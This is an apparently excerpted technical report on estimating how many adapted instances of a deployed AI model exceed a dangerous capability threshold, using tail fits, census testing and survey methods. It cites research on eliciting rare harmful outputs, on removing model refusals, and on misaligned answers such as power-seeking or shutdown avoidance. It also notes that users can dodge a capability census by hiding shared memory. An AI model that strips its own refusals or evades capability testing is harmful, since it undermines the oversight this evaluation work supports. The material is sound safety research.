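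The correction gives each sampled instance a weight of 1/π, the number of instances it represents. The 16 dangerous instances then have a weight of one each and total 16. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) describes two ways to estimate totals with such weights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the weighted values. The Hájek estimator also divides this sum by the sum of the weights and multiplies by the number of instances in the fleet.

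Bertail and colleagues added similar weights to the Hill estimator and proved that, under certain conditions on the inclusion probabilities, it converges to the true tail index as the sample grows. The natural equivalent for a generalized Pareto fit is to multiply each instance's log-likelihood term by its weight. The share above the cut-off, ζ, must be weighted in the same way, and the usual standard error formula no longer applies.

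Very unequal weights can make the estimate unstable. If a one-hour instance in the sample scored above 0.8, perhaps because its owner had imported a powerful memory from elsewhere, it would add 1,500 to the estimated number of dangerous instances. If the sample missed all such instances, the estimate would be too low. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019) note that the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator becomes large when inclusion probabilities differ greatly. They limit the weights by raising all probabilities below a chosen minimum to that minimum, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias.

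That bias is in the wrong direction for a safety estimate. With a minimum of 1/500, the surprising one-hour instance would count as 500 instances instead of 1,500. A better solution is to sample light users somewhat more often, so that no instance represents so many others.

### Making the tail depend on volume

The worked fit used only scores, but a provider's logs can show the adaptation volume of every instance in the fleet, including those it has not tested. Davison and Smith proposed in 1990 that the parameters of a tail could depend on other measured quantities, as in a regression. McNeil mentions their approach as a way to handle trends and seasons. In a fleet, the developer can let the tail of capability depend on volume:

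share above T at volume v = ζ(v) × (1 + ξ(T - u)/σ(v))^(-1/ξ).

Here ζ(v) is the share of instances with volume v that score above the cut-off, and T is the capability threshold, on the same scale as u. A simple choice for the scale parameter is ln σ(v) = b_0 + b_1 ln v, where the developer estimates b_0 and b_1 from the data along with ξ. The developer can estimate ζ(v) with a separate regression. Summing the resulting probabilities over every instance in the logs gives the expected number above the threshold.

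Robben and Kleinow applied this kind of model to lifespan. They let the logarithm of σ depend on sex, household type, civil status and region of origin, but used a single ξ for everyone. Giving each group its own ξ did not improve the fit and could have implied that some groups have a maximum lifespan while others have none. The estimated limits differed by several years between groups. For Belgian-born widows, the limit was 115.6 years for those in institutions and 120.7 for those living alone. Robben and Kleinow caution that living alone at 100 is partly a sign of good health, so household type may not itself cause the difference.

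In a fleet, users' skill may also explain part of the apparent effect of volume, but that does not distort a count of today's dangerous instances.

The main advantage is that the developer no longer has to extrapolate the distribution of volume. In the worked fit, one estimate of ξ had to capture both how many instances have thousands of hours and how those hours affect capability. With the logs, the developer can count those instances exactly. If the provider imposes a limit that cuts off the tail of volume at 3,000 hours, the developer can see it in the logs, but would almost certainly miss it in a fit to 100 scores.

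The model also accounts for differences between instances with equal volume. Suppose log-odds at each volume are normally distributed around the learning curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The number of instances above 0.8 then rises from 16 to 48. Many more instances are just below the threshold volume than above it, so this variation moves more instances above a score of 0.8 than below it. A developer who looked only at the average score for each volume would miss two-thirds of the dangerous instances.

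The relationship between volume and capability remains uncertain at the highest volumes. In a random sample of 2,000, the most adapted instance typically has about 200 hours, so the developer would have to extrapolate ζ(v) and σ(v) from there to 10,000 hours. Combining the two refinements largely avoids this extrapolation, because a sample drawn in proportion to volume includes all the instances above 1,500 hours and many with several hundred. The developer can then estimate the relationship over nearly the whole range of volumes in the fleet.

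## How reliable tail estimates have been for language models

Since early 2025, researchers have tested several ways to forecast a language model's rarest and worst behaviour from a modest sample. Their results are the best available evidence on how well a tail fit might work for a fleet, but they are indirect because the studies compare prompts sent to one model rather than the instances a developer would need to compare.

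### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A model that normally refuses a harmful request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

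Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = -ln(-ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. A straight line on this plot means an exponential tail, so the method is a tail fit with ξ fixed at 0 on the ψ scale. Ten scores are enough only because ξ is fixed, since estimating it too would give a standard error of about 0.3.

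The main experiment concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and Jones and colleagues measured how likely four models were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. For deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the straight line fitted to the sample's top ten forecast the highest probability with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A lognormal fitted to the whole sample had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, and the lognormal's 72 percent.

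A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error of a factor of 50. About 72 percent of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the straight-line method's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude. The lognormal's error hardly changed (2.10 and 2.03), because extra data from the bulk of the distribution did little to correct its fitted tail.

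Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, which is closer to counting the instances above a capability threshold. They chose cases in which, on average, fewer than one prompt per sample exceeded that probability. The straight-line forecast was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, and the lognormal forecast by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. In the example fleet, a sixfold error would change the count of instances above the threshold from 16 to about 3 or about 100. Averaging the forecasts from many samples halved the straight line's error, so much of that error came from random variation between samples, which a developer with only one sample cannot average out.

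Most of these experiments used the probability of a fixed sentence or key word, which a developer can read directly from the model's calculations. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for useful instructions. About 75 percent of the forecasts were correct about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

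### From prompts to instances

To apply these results to a fleet, a developer has to treat each instance as a prompt and its capability as an elicitation probability. No one has tested this analogy on a real fleet.

In the closest experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical advice. A system prompt is the standing instructions that give a model its role. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each prompt. Some answers were signs of misalignment, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Different system prompts turn one model into many slightly different ones, but a paragraph of instructions is a much smaller change than months of accumulated memory.

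On single questions, the tail method's straight-line forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal forecasts. But the two methods had similar errors when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. That combined measure is the better guide to a fleet's capability, because capability is an average over many tasks.

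Prompts are also easier to sample than instances. One model wrote all the prompts for a given substance, each independently and from the same instructions, whereas instances come from users with different aims and may share memories. A researcher can check a forecast by generating another 90,000 prompts, while a developer is limited to the customers it has.

### Why a straight line overshoots or falls short

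Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the straight-line method's errors come from. One source is a bias towards forecasts that are too high, which appears even if the tail is exactly exponential. The method treats the highest of M scores as the level that one prompt in M + 1 exceeds. That share is correct on average, but the line uses the logarithm of the share, and the top score is typically rarer than the assumed logarithm implies. The method therefore overestimates how fast scores rise with rarity.

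The bias grows as the forecast extends further. Suppose a developer fits a line to the ten highest log-odds in a sample of 1,000 from the example fleet and extends it to the one-in-a-million level. By Schwarzer and Niekum's calculation, the forecast log-odds would be about 0.95 too high on average, so the developer would expect a score of 0.96 instead of the true 0.91. This bias probably helps explain why only 34 percent of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Assigning slightly different shares to the top scores can remove the average bias, but not the scatter.

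The other errors depend on the shape of the tail. The line forecasts too low when the tail is heavier than exponential, because scores then rise faster and faster with rarity, and too high when the tail is lighter. For example, Schwarzer and Niekum scored real user prompts by the length of the model's response and by its toxicity according to a classifier. Both scores have a practical maximum, and the forecasts exceeded it.

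A tail's curvature can differ between two sensible scales. The example fleet's tail is exactly exponential in log-odds but bends slightly on the ψ scale. Extending a line through the ψ scores exceeded by one instance in 100 and one in 1,000 would predict 6 instances above the threshold instead of 16. This calculation has no sampling error, so the whole difference comes from the choice of scale.

### Groups that a sample misses

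Tail estimates fail most seriously when the deployment contains a rare, high-scoring group that is missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts from real users that carried a toxicity label. The score was the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for every model.

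Let ε be the group's share of the population, M the sample size and N the size of the deployment. The probability that the group is absent from the sample but present in the deployment is

(1 - ε)^M × (1 - (1 - ε)^N),

or about e^(-Mε) × (1 - e^(-Nε)). The danger is greatest when Mε is well below 1 and Nε well above it.

Suppose that 100 firms in the example fleet fine-tune their instances on private archives of network intrusions, and that all 100 instances exceed the capability threshold. A random sample of 2,000 would have an 82 percent chance of missing all of them. The tail fit could then describe the other instances perfectly and give an estimate of 16 instances above the threshold, when the true number would be 116. A goodness-of-fit test could not detect the error, because the sample would contain none of the 100. The developer would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95 percent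 chance of including at least one of them.

Including a dangerous instance would create a different problem, because the forecast depends heavily on whether the sample contains one or two members of a rare group. In a simple random sample of 2,000, each instance represents 500, so with one dangerous instance in the sample, a direct count would put the total at 500. A fitted curve would change less, but a single instance could still shift it considerably.

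Sampling in proportion to adaptation volume helps only if the group has a large recorded volume. Firms that fine-tune on their archives may not have one, but the provider's records would still show that they used fine-tuning. A developer can therefore divide the fleet by kind of adaptation, such as fine-tuning, imported memory or custom tools, and test some instances from each group, however small. This protects only against unusual groups that the developer has thought to record.

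Schwarzer and Niekum propose instead to train the model itself until the forecasts become accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could train a base model this way, but each user's later adaptation might change the tail again.

### Forecasts without a fitted curve

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on measuring each prompt's risk more accurately. It first shows why a few samples per prompt are not enough. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of them.

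Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers made harmful answers more common by altering the model's internal activations. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The technique may not work for capability tests, because a model that refuses is usually able to give the harmful answer, whereas no simple change will make an instance solve a problem that is beyond it.

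With these estimates, Angell and colleagues predicted the risk of prompts they had held back. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 prompts. They assigned 30 percent of these at random to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 - F(τ)^n.

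The predictions agreed well with the deployment set at a range of levels, but the random split made the test easier than a real forecast because almost every request had rewrites in both sets. Checking a fleet forecast on instances that share memories with the sampled ones would be an equivalent mistake.

The formula also uses only the observed distribution, so it gives zero probability to any score above the highest in the evaluation set. A typical random sample of 2,000 from the example fleet contains no instance above the threshold, so F(0.8) is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero. The experiment therefore supports careful measurement of individual scores more than extrapolation.

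The rewrites kept the meaning of a request but often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one question to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A capability test with only one wording per task could similarly misjudge an instance.

### Five checks on an estimated shape

The straight-line method does not require estimating ξ. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines what can go wrong when an analyst does estimate it. Zhou asked whether ξ could distinguish two language models with the same average score and equally bad worst cases. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 sentence openings from a standard toxicity benchmark, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the completions from 0 to 1.

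Zhou fixed five checks before the full runs. A comparison of two models had to pass all of them:

1. The difference between their mean scores is within a small tolerance.
2. The difference between the means of their worst tenths is also within a tolerance.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, meaning scores above the cut-off. The minimum is 500.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
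5. The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moves up or down by two percentile points.

Even then, Zhou would report a difference in shape only if the two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10 and their 95 percent intervals did not overlap.

The required number of exceedances follows from the standard error of ξ given earlier, (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δξ at the usual 5 percent significance level, an analyst needs that difference to be at least 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

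n ≥ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)² for each group.

When ξ is near 0, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if the cut-off is the 95th percentile. A difference of 0.20 takes 393 exceedances, and a difference of 0.05 takes 6,280. Heavier tails require more, about 5,700 for a difference of 0.10 when ξ is 0.9. Zhou calls these minimums necessary but not sufficient, because the full rule is stricter than the significance test used to calculate them. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90 percent of trials but a difference of 0.10 in less than half.

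The checks prevented three false findings. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and the estimate of ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97. With only 100 exceedances for each estimate, that difference of 0.28 was barely more than one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, it shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had comfortably passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing that test did not show that the sample was large enough.

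Another false finding came from the scale. On Detoxify's scores from 0 to 1, the estimates of ξ at the 95th percentile were 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. Mistral-Nemo's estimate at the 99th percentile was -1.01, which would mean a sharply bounded tail, and the same scores could not have both shapes. Many completions scored just below the maximum of 1, and the fit failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, all four passed at the 99th percentile, with ξ between -0.18 and 0. Real data thus show the same scale dependence that follows from the mathematics of the example fleet.

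The third false finding depended on the cut-off. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five cut-offs, and one pair seemed to differ by 0.139 at the 97th percentile. An analyst who had tried only that cut-off could have published the result. But one model's estimate varied across the range of cut-offs with a standard deviation of 0.17, and the apparent difference failed the stability check.

No pair passed every requirement. Only one pair was similar enough in both means to test the question, and its estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Zhou reports finding no large difference but doesn't claim that none exists. This caution is justified because the final comparison used the 99th percentile, which left only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than Zhou's own minimum. Zhou also had no real data set with a known difference in shape, so the checks have been shown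 to reject false claims but have not yet confirmed a true one outside simulations.

Zhou repeated the analysis with a score that has no maximum, based on how improbable each completion was under another model. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every cut-off. The highest scores came from a mixture of program code, web-page boilerplate and formatting debris, which had little in common except being unusual. The top of a fleet could be a similar mixture of coding agents, fine-tuned scientific models and copies of one firm's memory, so one curve might not fit them all.

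Zhou's formula is for the difference between two groups, but a developer usually wants one fleet's ξ. Using the same standard error, a developer needs 384 exceedances to estimate a ξ near 0 to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence, which means testing about 7,700 instances if the cut-off is at the 95th percentile. That is still too imprecise for a useful count. If the average excess stays the same, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated number of instances above the example fleet's threshold from 16 to either 0.1 or 83. Halving the error narrows the range to between 3 and 42 but requires testing about 31,000 instances.

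### Noise in individual scores

The calculations so far assume that each instance's score is exact. In practice, a developer estimates capability from a limited number of tasks, and luck affects the result. The highest measured scores come disproportionately from lucky instances, so the top of the measured distribution is higher than the top of the true one.

For an exponential tail with scale σ, we can calculate the effect exactly if the noise is normal, independent of capability and has the same standard deviation s for every instance. The noise leaves ξ at 0 but multiplies the share above any high level by

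e^(s²/(2σ²)).

In the example fleet's log-odds, σ is 1/3. The noise depends on the number of tasks in the test. An instance that truly succeeds on 80 percent of tasks has a standard deviation of about 1/√(0.16r) in log-odds after r tasks. Applying that value to the whole fleet gives these approximate results:

| Tasks per instance | Noise in log-odds | Instances that appear to exceed 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
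| 25 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 21 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 17 |
| No noise | 0 | 16 |

With 25 tasks, the developer would report 48 dangerous instances, three times the true number. Real differences of the same size between instances with equal volumes would also produce a count of 48, as in the previous section, but all 48 would then be above the threshold. The developer can't distinguish these two situations from a single round of testing.

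Noise does less harm in a heavy tail, because the gaps between the top instances keep growing until noise of a fixed size hardly matters. It does the most harm when the true tail is bounded. The best instances then cluster just below the limit, and a little noise is enough to push some of their measured scores past it. The fit includes these scores in the tail, so the estimate of ξ moves from negative towards zero and the estimated maximum is too high.

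Suppose again that learning in the example fleet stops at 1,000 hours, so that the 32 most adapted instances all have a true score of 0.76, below the threshold of 0.8. If the developer tests each on 100 tasks and the score is the share of tasks passed, about five of the 32 will score above 0.8 by luck. With 1,000 tasks each, the expected number falls to 0.04. The shorter test would make it look as if a few instances had crossed the threshold, even though the fleet has plateaued below it.

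Repeated testing reduces the noise and also lets the developer measure it. If every instance takes two equally long tests with different tasks, the difference between its two scores has a variance of 2s², so the developer can estimate s from these differences and correct the count. In the example with 25 tasks, dividing 48 by e^(0.5²/(2/9)), or 3.1, recovers the true number of 16. The correction relies on the assumptions behind the formula, so a small correction is more trustworthy than a large one.

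The second test needs new tasks. Repeating the same tasks averages out variation between runs, but an instance whose memory happens to contain the answer to one of them will benefit every time.

### No published fit across instances

No published study seems to fit a tail to capability across the adapted instances of a deployed model. Recent work on rare behaviour still compares prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), for example, avoids extrapolation by sampling in stages. The method tests a set of random prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the most severe responses, and generates variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as severe. It then repeats this at a higher level of severity. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, those that remain after four stages represent one in 10,000 of the original distribution.

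The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. But the probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method would also be hard to apply to a fleet. It works because a researcher can easily create a slightly different prompt. A developer could copy a strong instance and train it further, but doing so would not show how many such instances customers already have.

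### What to check in a tail estimate

A developer who publishes an estimate of a fleet's most capable instances should give readers enough information to check the following:

- How the developer chose the instances, and how many of the exceedances come from separate histories.
- Which kinds of adaptation the sample includes. If a random sample of n instances contains none of a given kind, that kind could still make up 3/n of the fleet.
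- The capability scale, which the developer should choose before seeing the results, and whether any scores pile up at a maximum.
- The estimates at every cut-off the developer tried, with the number of exceedances at each.
- A 95 percent interval for the number of instances above the capability threshold. An interval for ξ alone can look narrow while the number remains almost unknown.
- The number of tasks per instance, and how closely two tests with different tasks agree.
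- The results of forecasting instances that the developer had already tested but left out of the fit, with related instances kept on the same side of the split.

In the last and most direct check, a developer who has tested 20,000 instances fits the tail to 2,000 of them and predicts the highest score among the other 18,000. Repeating this with many random splits shows how often the forecasts are too low. However, this only tests extrapolation to a group nine times as large as the sample, while a fleet of a million would be 500 times as large.

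## Testing every one of the most adapted instances

A provider's logs show which instances have the most adaptation, so a developer can select them directly instead of relying on a random sample to include them. Census testing means testing every instance above a chosen adaptation volume. In the example fleet, a cut-off of 100 hours selects 1,000 instances. The random sample was the same size, but it would almost certainly have missed every instance above the capability threshold.

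### Origins in survey sampling

Business surveys face a similar problem, because a few very large firms can dominate a total. Statisticians therefore divide the firms into a take-all stratum, in which they survey every firm, and a take-some stratum, from which they draw a random sample. Dalenius in 1950 and Glasser in 1962 gave approximate rules for the boundary between the two when the sample size is fixed. *On the inclusion of large units in simple random sampling* (1979) took the required precision as fixed instead, because survey planners often have a target for precision rather than sample size. Hidiroglou's 1986 algorithm finds the boundary that achieves a given precision with the smallest total sample. *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988) extended this to several take-some strata.

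The variance of the estimated mean shows why a take-all stratum helps. If stratum h has N_h of the N units, n_h of them are in the sample, and the values have variance S_h², then

variance = sum over strata of (N_h/N)² × (1/n_h - 1/N_h) × S_h².

A stratum's term in the variance is zero when n_h equals N_h. The largest units usually differ most from one another, so including all of them can make the estimate much more precise. Baillargeon and Rivest (2011), in *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, give an example with real estate values in 284 Swedish municipalities. A sample of 41 that included ten of the 15 largest had a standard error of 4.87 percent of the mean. Adding the other five reduced it to 2.29 percent.

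These designs are meant to estimate a mean or total precisely. A developer looking for dangerous instances can divide them the same way but needs a different rule for setting the boundary.

### What samples miss in wealth surveys

Surveys of household wealth undersample the rich, who decline to take part more often than others, and so underestimate their share of wealth. Vermeulen (2018), in *How Fat is the Top Tail of the Wealth Distribution?*, combined surveys with Forbes magazine's list of billionaires. In his simulations, adding only a few extreme observations removed the bias.

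Bach, Thiemann and Zucco (2018), in *Looking for the missing rich*, applied the method to two rounds of a European survey, mainly using national rich lists. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the survey and the list together, then used it to fill in the missing fortunes. This raised the estimated share of wealth held by the top 1 percent of German households from 24 to 31 percent in the first round and from 24 to 33 percent in the second. The changes were smaller in France (18 to 22 percent and 19 to 22 percent) and in Spain (four points in both rounds).

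The French and Spanish surveys used tax records to find wealthy households, while the German survey only looked for high-income municipalities. In the first round, 69 percent of the French households took part, as the law required, compared with 19 percent of the German ones. Germany oversampled its wealthiest tenth almost as heavily as France, so favouring the top tenth was not enough to capture the very top. A developer with complete logs is closer to the position of the French and Spanish surveys.

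The adjusted shares are still estimates, because the fitted curve fills the gap between the survey and the list, and the lists contain errors. Some people asked the German magazine to remove their names, and it listed families as single entries. When Bach and colleagues divided these fortunes among the likely number of households, the average entry fell from €1.91 billion to €1.36 billion in the first round. A developer can make the same kind of mistake by treating several instances as one.

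### What a census establishes

A census removes sampling error for the instances it covers. If a developer tests all 1,000 instances above 100 hours and 46 exceed the threshold, that count doesn't depend on which instances were sampled. The result is still limited to the date and the tests used, since an instance may learn more the next week and a test of computer intrusion doesn't measure skill in biology. Individual scores also contain noise.

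A census gives no direct information about the instances below the volume cut-off. To conclude that few of them are dangerous, the developer must assume that instances with higher volumes are generally more capable. The relationship doesn't have to be exact, but most of the dangerous instances must have high volumes.

There are several reasons to doubt that premise. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that a relatively small initial memory produced most of an agent's gain, and that enlarging it brought diminishing improvements. Where gains level off like this, differences in volume matter less than other differences between instances.

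Experience of the wrong kind can reduce capability. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the memory method that worked best when an agent's tools changed dropped to a 4.4 percent pass rate when the agent's skills changed instead, while most other memory methods stayed close to the result without memory. Lessons about using tools probably led the agent away from the procedures in its skills.

Instances can also differ after identical experience. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, gave web-browsing agents the same tasks in the same order three times, starting each run with an empty memory. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the pass rate varied more between runs when the agents had memory than when they didn't. The largest gap between the best and worst run was 10.4 percentage points, but that was only five tasks in a set of 48.

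Early luck explains some of this variation. When a map website failed to load, an agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method and used it again. Agents that saved the formula earlier retrieved it more often.

The order of the tasks also mattered. With one of the two memory methods, agents passed 56.3 percent of tasks in the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but 49.8 percent in a shuffled order, a difference of 0.26 in log-odds at the same volume. Agents without memory passed 54.8 percent.

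Scores also varied between repeated runs of other systems. In *ERSkill* (2026), the standard deviation over five runs stayed below 6.4 percent of the mean score. *PAST-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06 around an average score of 0.66 for two personal agents, or about 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds. But these experiments repeated the same tasks with the same feedback. Real users assign different tasks and give different feedback, so scores probably vary more across a fleet. The calculation below assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, which is a guess.

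### How many dangerous instances the top volumes contain

Let x be the log-odds that the learning curve gives for an instance's volume, and ε the instance's departure from the curve, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The instance exceeds the capability threshold T, which is 1.39 in log-odds, if x is above T - ε. In the example fleet, the share of instances for which this holds is

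0.001 × e^(-3(T - ε)) = 0.001 × e^(-3T) × e^(3ε).

The 3 is α/β, the tail index of volume divided by the exponent of the learning curve. The average of e^(3ε) over a normal distribution is e^(9s²/2), so variation multiplies the number of instances above a high threshold by

**exp((α/β)² s²/2)**.

When s is 0.5, this factor is e^1.125, or 3.08, which is why the number of instances above 0.8 rises from about 16 to about 48. Most of the 48 have less than 1,600 hours, and an instance that scores exactly 0.8 typically has about 360.

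Suppose the developer tests the K instances with the highest volumes, and x_K is the curve's log-odds at the lowest volume among them. The expected number above the threshold is then

found = K × Φ((x_K - T)/s) + 48.1 × Φ((T - 3s² - x_K)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the number the developer would find if all K instances had exactly the lowest volume. The second adds those that exceed the threshold because their volumes are higher.

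For the top 100, the lowest volume is 464 hours and x_K is 0.77. The first term is 100 × Φ(-1.24), or 10.8, and the second is 48.1 × Φ(-0.26), or 19.1, so the developer should find about 30. For the top 1,000, x_K is 0 and the terms are 2.8 and 43.2, so it should find about 46.

| Instances tested | Lowest volume (hours) | Expected number found above 0.8 | Expected number missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
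| 16 | 1,600 | 11 | 37 |
| 100 | 464 | 30 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 48 | 0.04 |

If the developer set the volume cut-off where the learning curve crosses the threshold, it would miss more than three-quarters of the dangerous instances, as the first row shows.

The necessary size of the census also depends on what the developer wants to know. The top 100 instances by volume have nearly a 99 percent chance of including the most capable one, but they contain fewer than two-thirds of the instances above the threshold.

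These results are sensitive to s. If s were 1 instead of 0.5, about 1,170 instances would exceed the threshold, and a census of the top 1,000 by volume would miss all but about 160 of them.

The census can reveal this problem, because if dangerous instances are still common near the bottom of it, many more probably lie below. When s is 0.5, about 30 percent of the top 100 instances exceed the threshold, but only 1.8 percent of the next 900 do. When s is 1, the figures are 39 and 13 percent.

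### Setting the volume cut-off

A developer can choose the volume cut-off by weighing the cost of one more test against the risk of leaving an instance untested. Let p(v) be the probability that an instance with volume v exceeds the threshold, c the cost of testing it, and B the amount the developer would pay to avoid missing a dangerous one. The developer should test the instance if

p(v) × B > c.

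Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $200 and B is $1 million. The developer should test every instance with at least one chance in 5,000 of exceeding the threshold. With s at 0.5, these are the roughly 3,200 instances above about 46 hours, and testing them costs about $630,000. The expected number of dangerous instances below the cut-off is about 0.4.

The developer doesn't know in advance the learning curve or the spread that p(v) depends on. It can start testing at the highest volumes and work downwards, updating its estimates of both after each batch. It should stop only when the estimated risk below the cut-off is acceptable under a pessimistic value of s, not just because one batch contains no dangerous instance.

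The census should select instances by other criteria as well as volume. Baillargeon and Rivest note that a survey can also require including units that are extreme on a second variable or have a history of volatility. The developer of a fleet could add every instance with fine-tuned weights or imported memory, and any that scored unusually high for its volume in an earlier test.

### Combining the census with a sample of the rest

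The developer can divide the instances below the volume cut-off into groups by volume and test a random sample from each. If group h has N_h instances and the developer tests n_h of them, the estimate for the whole fleet is

number above T = number found in the census + sum over groups of (N_h/n_h) × number found in the sample from h.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator described earlier, with a weight of one for every instance in the census.

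Suppose the developer tests the top 1,000 instances and finds 46 above the threshold. A random 1,000 of the remaining 999,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate stays at 46. But by the rule of 3/n, up to about 3,000 of the remaining instances could be above the threshold. Testing 3,000 of the next 9,000 instances by volume would give a much tighter limit for that group. If none of the 3,000 exceeded the threshold, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that at most seven of the 9,000 did.

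The other 990,000 instances have less than 22 hours. No sample of practical size can show that none of them is dangerous, so the developer has to rely on the spread of scores around the learning curve. If s is 0.5, an instance with 22 hours would have to be 4.3 standard deviations above the curve to exceed 0.8. A sample can show whether the spread is roughly that narrow among ordinary light users, but it would probably miss a few instances that became capable in some unusual way.

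### Testing a copy of someone else's instance

Testing the live instance could change it. An agent that stores lessons after every task would add the test to its memory, so a test of dangerous skills might improve those skills in a customer's account. The developer should instead copy the memory, skills, weights and workflow rules at the same moment, test the copy in isolation, and delete it afterwards. Restoring the copy to its original state before each task prevents earlier tasks from affecting later ones.

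A copy may be weaker than the original. If the live instance searches a company's database or runs its private software, the test needs a realistic substitute, or the developer will be measuring an agent without its best tools. Replaying a few of the instance's ordinary tasks would show whether the copy works as well as the original.

Access to private memory is partly a legal problem. The developer can run the tests automatically, so that no employee reads the memory, and keep only the scores. Even then, some contracts may forbid copying the memory, and the developer can't copy memory that a customer stores on its own servers. If the owners of 100 of the top 1,000 instances refuse, and refusal is unrelated to capability, the census will miss about five of the 46 dangerous instances. If those 100 are the most capable instances, it could miss all 46.

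*How Wealthy Are the Rich?* (Schulz and Milaković, 2021) uses German data to show that tiny differences in non-response change estimates of top wealth by an order of magnitude. A developer should therefore report the untested instances separately instead of assuming they resemble the tested ones. It could also make access for testing a condition of service above a certain volume, much as France makes its wealth survey compulsory.

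Some users split their work across accounts. If each account has its own memory, splitting the work also divides the adaptation, and it is correct to count each account's hours separately. But if a user regularly copies notes between 20 accounts with 80 hours each, every account may benefit from 1,600 hours of use while falling below the census threshold of 100. The developer should add together the hours of accounts that share memory. Common billing details and nearly identical memory entries can help identify these accounts, although a user who wants to avoid the census can hide both.

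### Weak elicitation

Testing every instance also gives misleading results if the tests don't draw out what each instance can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. The released version scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After further training removed the refusals and improved the model's skills, it scored above the baseline for human experts.

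If every instance in a fleet refuses dangerous tasks, they could all score near zero in a census. The developer can avoid this by combining each instance's memory and skills with a version of the base model that doesn't refuse. This is harder for an instance with fine-tuned weights, because removing its refusals requires more training, which may change what the instance can do.

The test should also give each instance enough time and suitable tools. Otherwise, the developer may measure which instances cope best with a poor test. The developer can check for this by retesting a few of the top instances under much more generous conditions. If their scores rise a lot, the scores across the whole census are probably too low.

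### Why the highest score is usually too high

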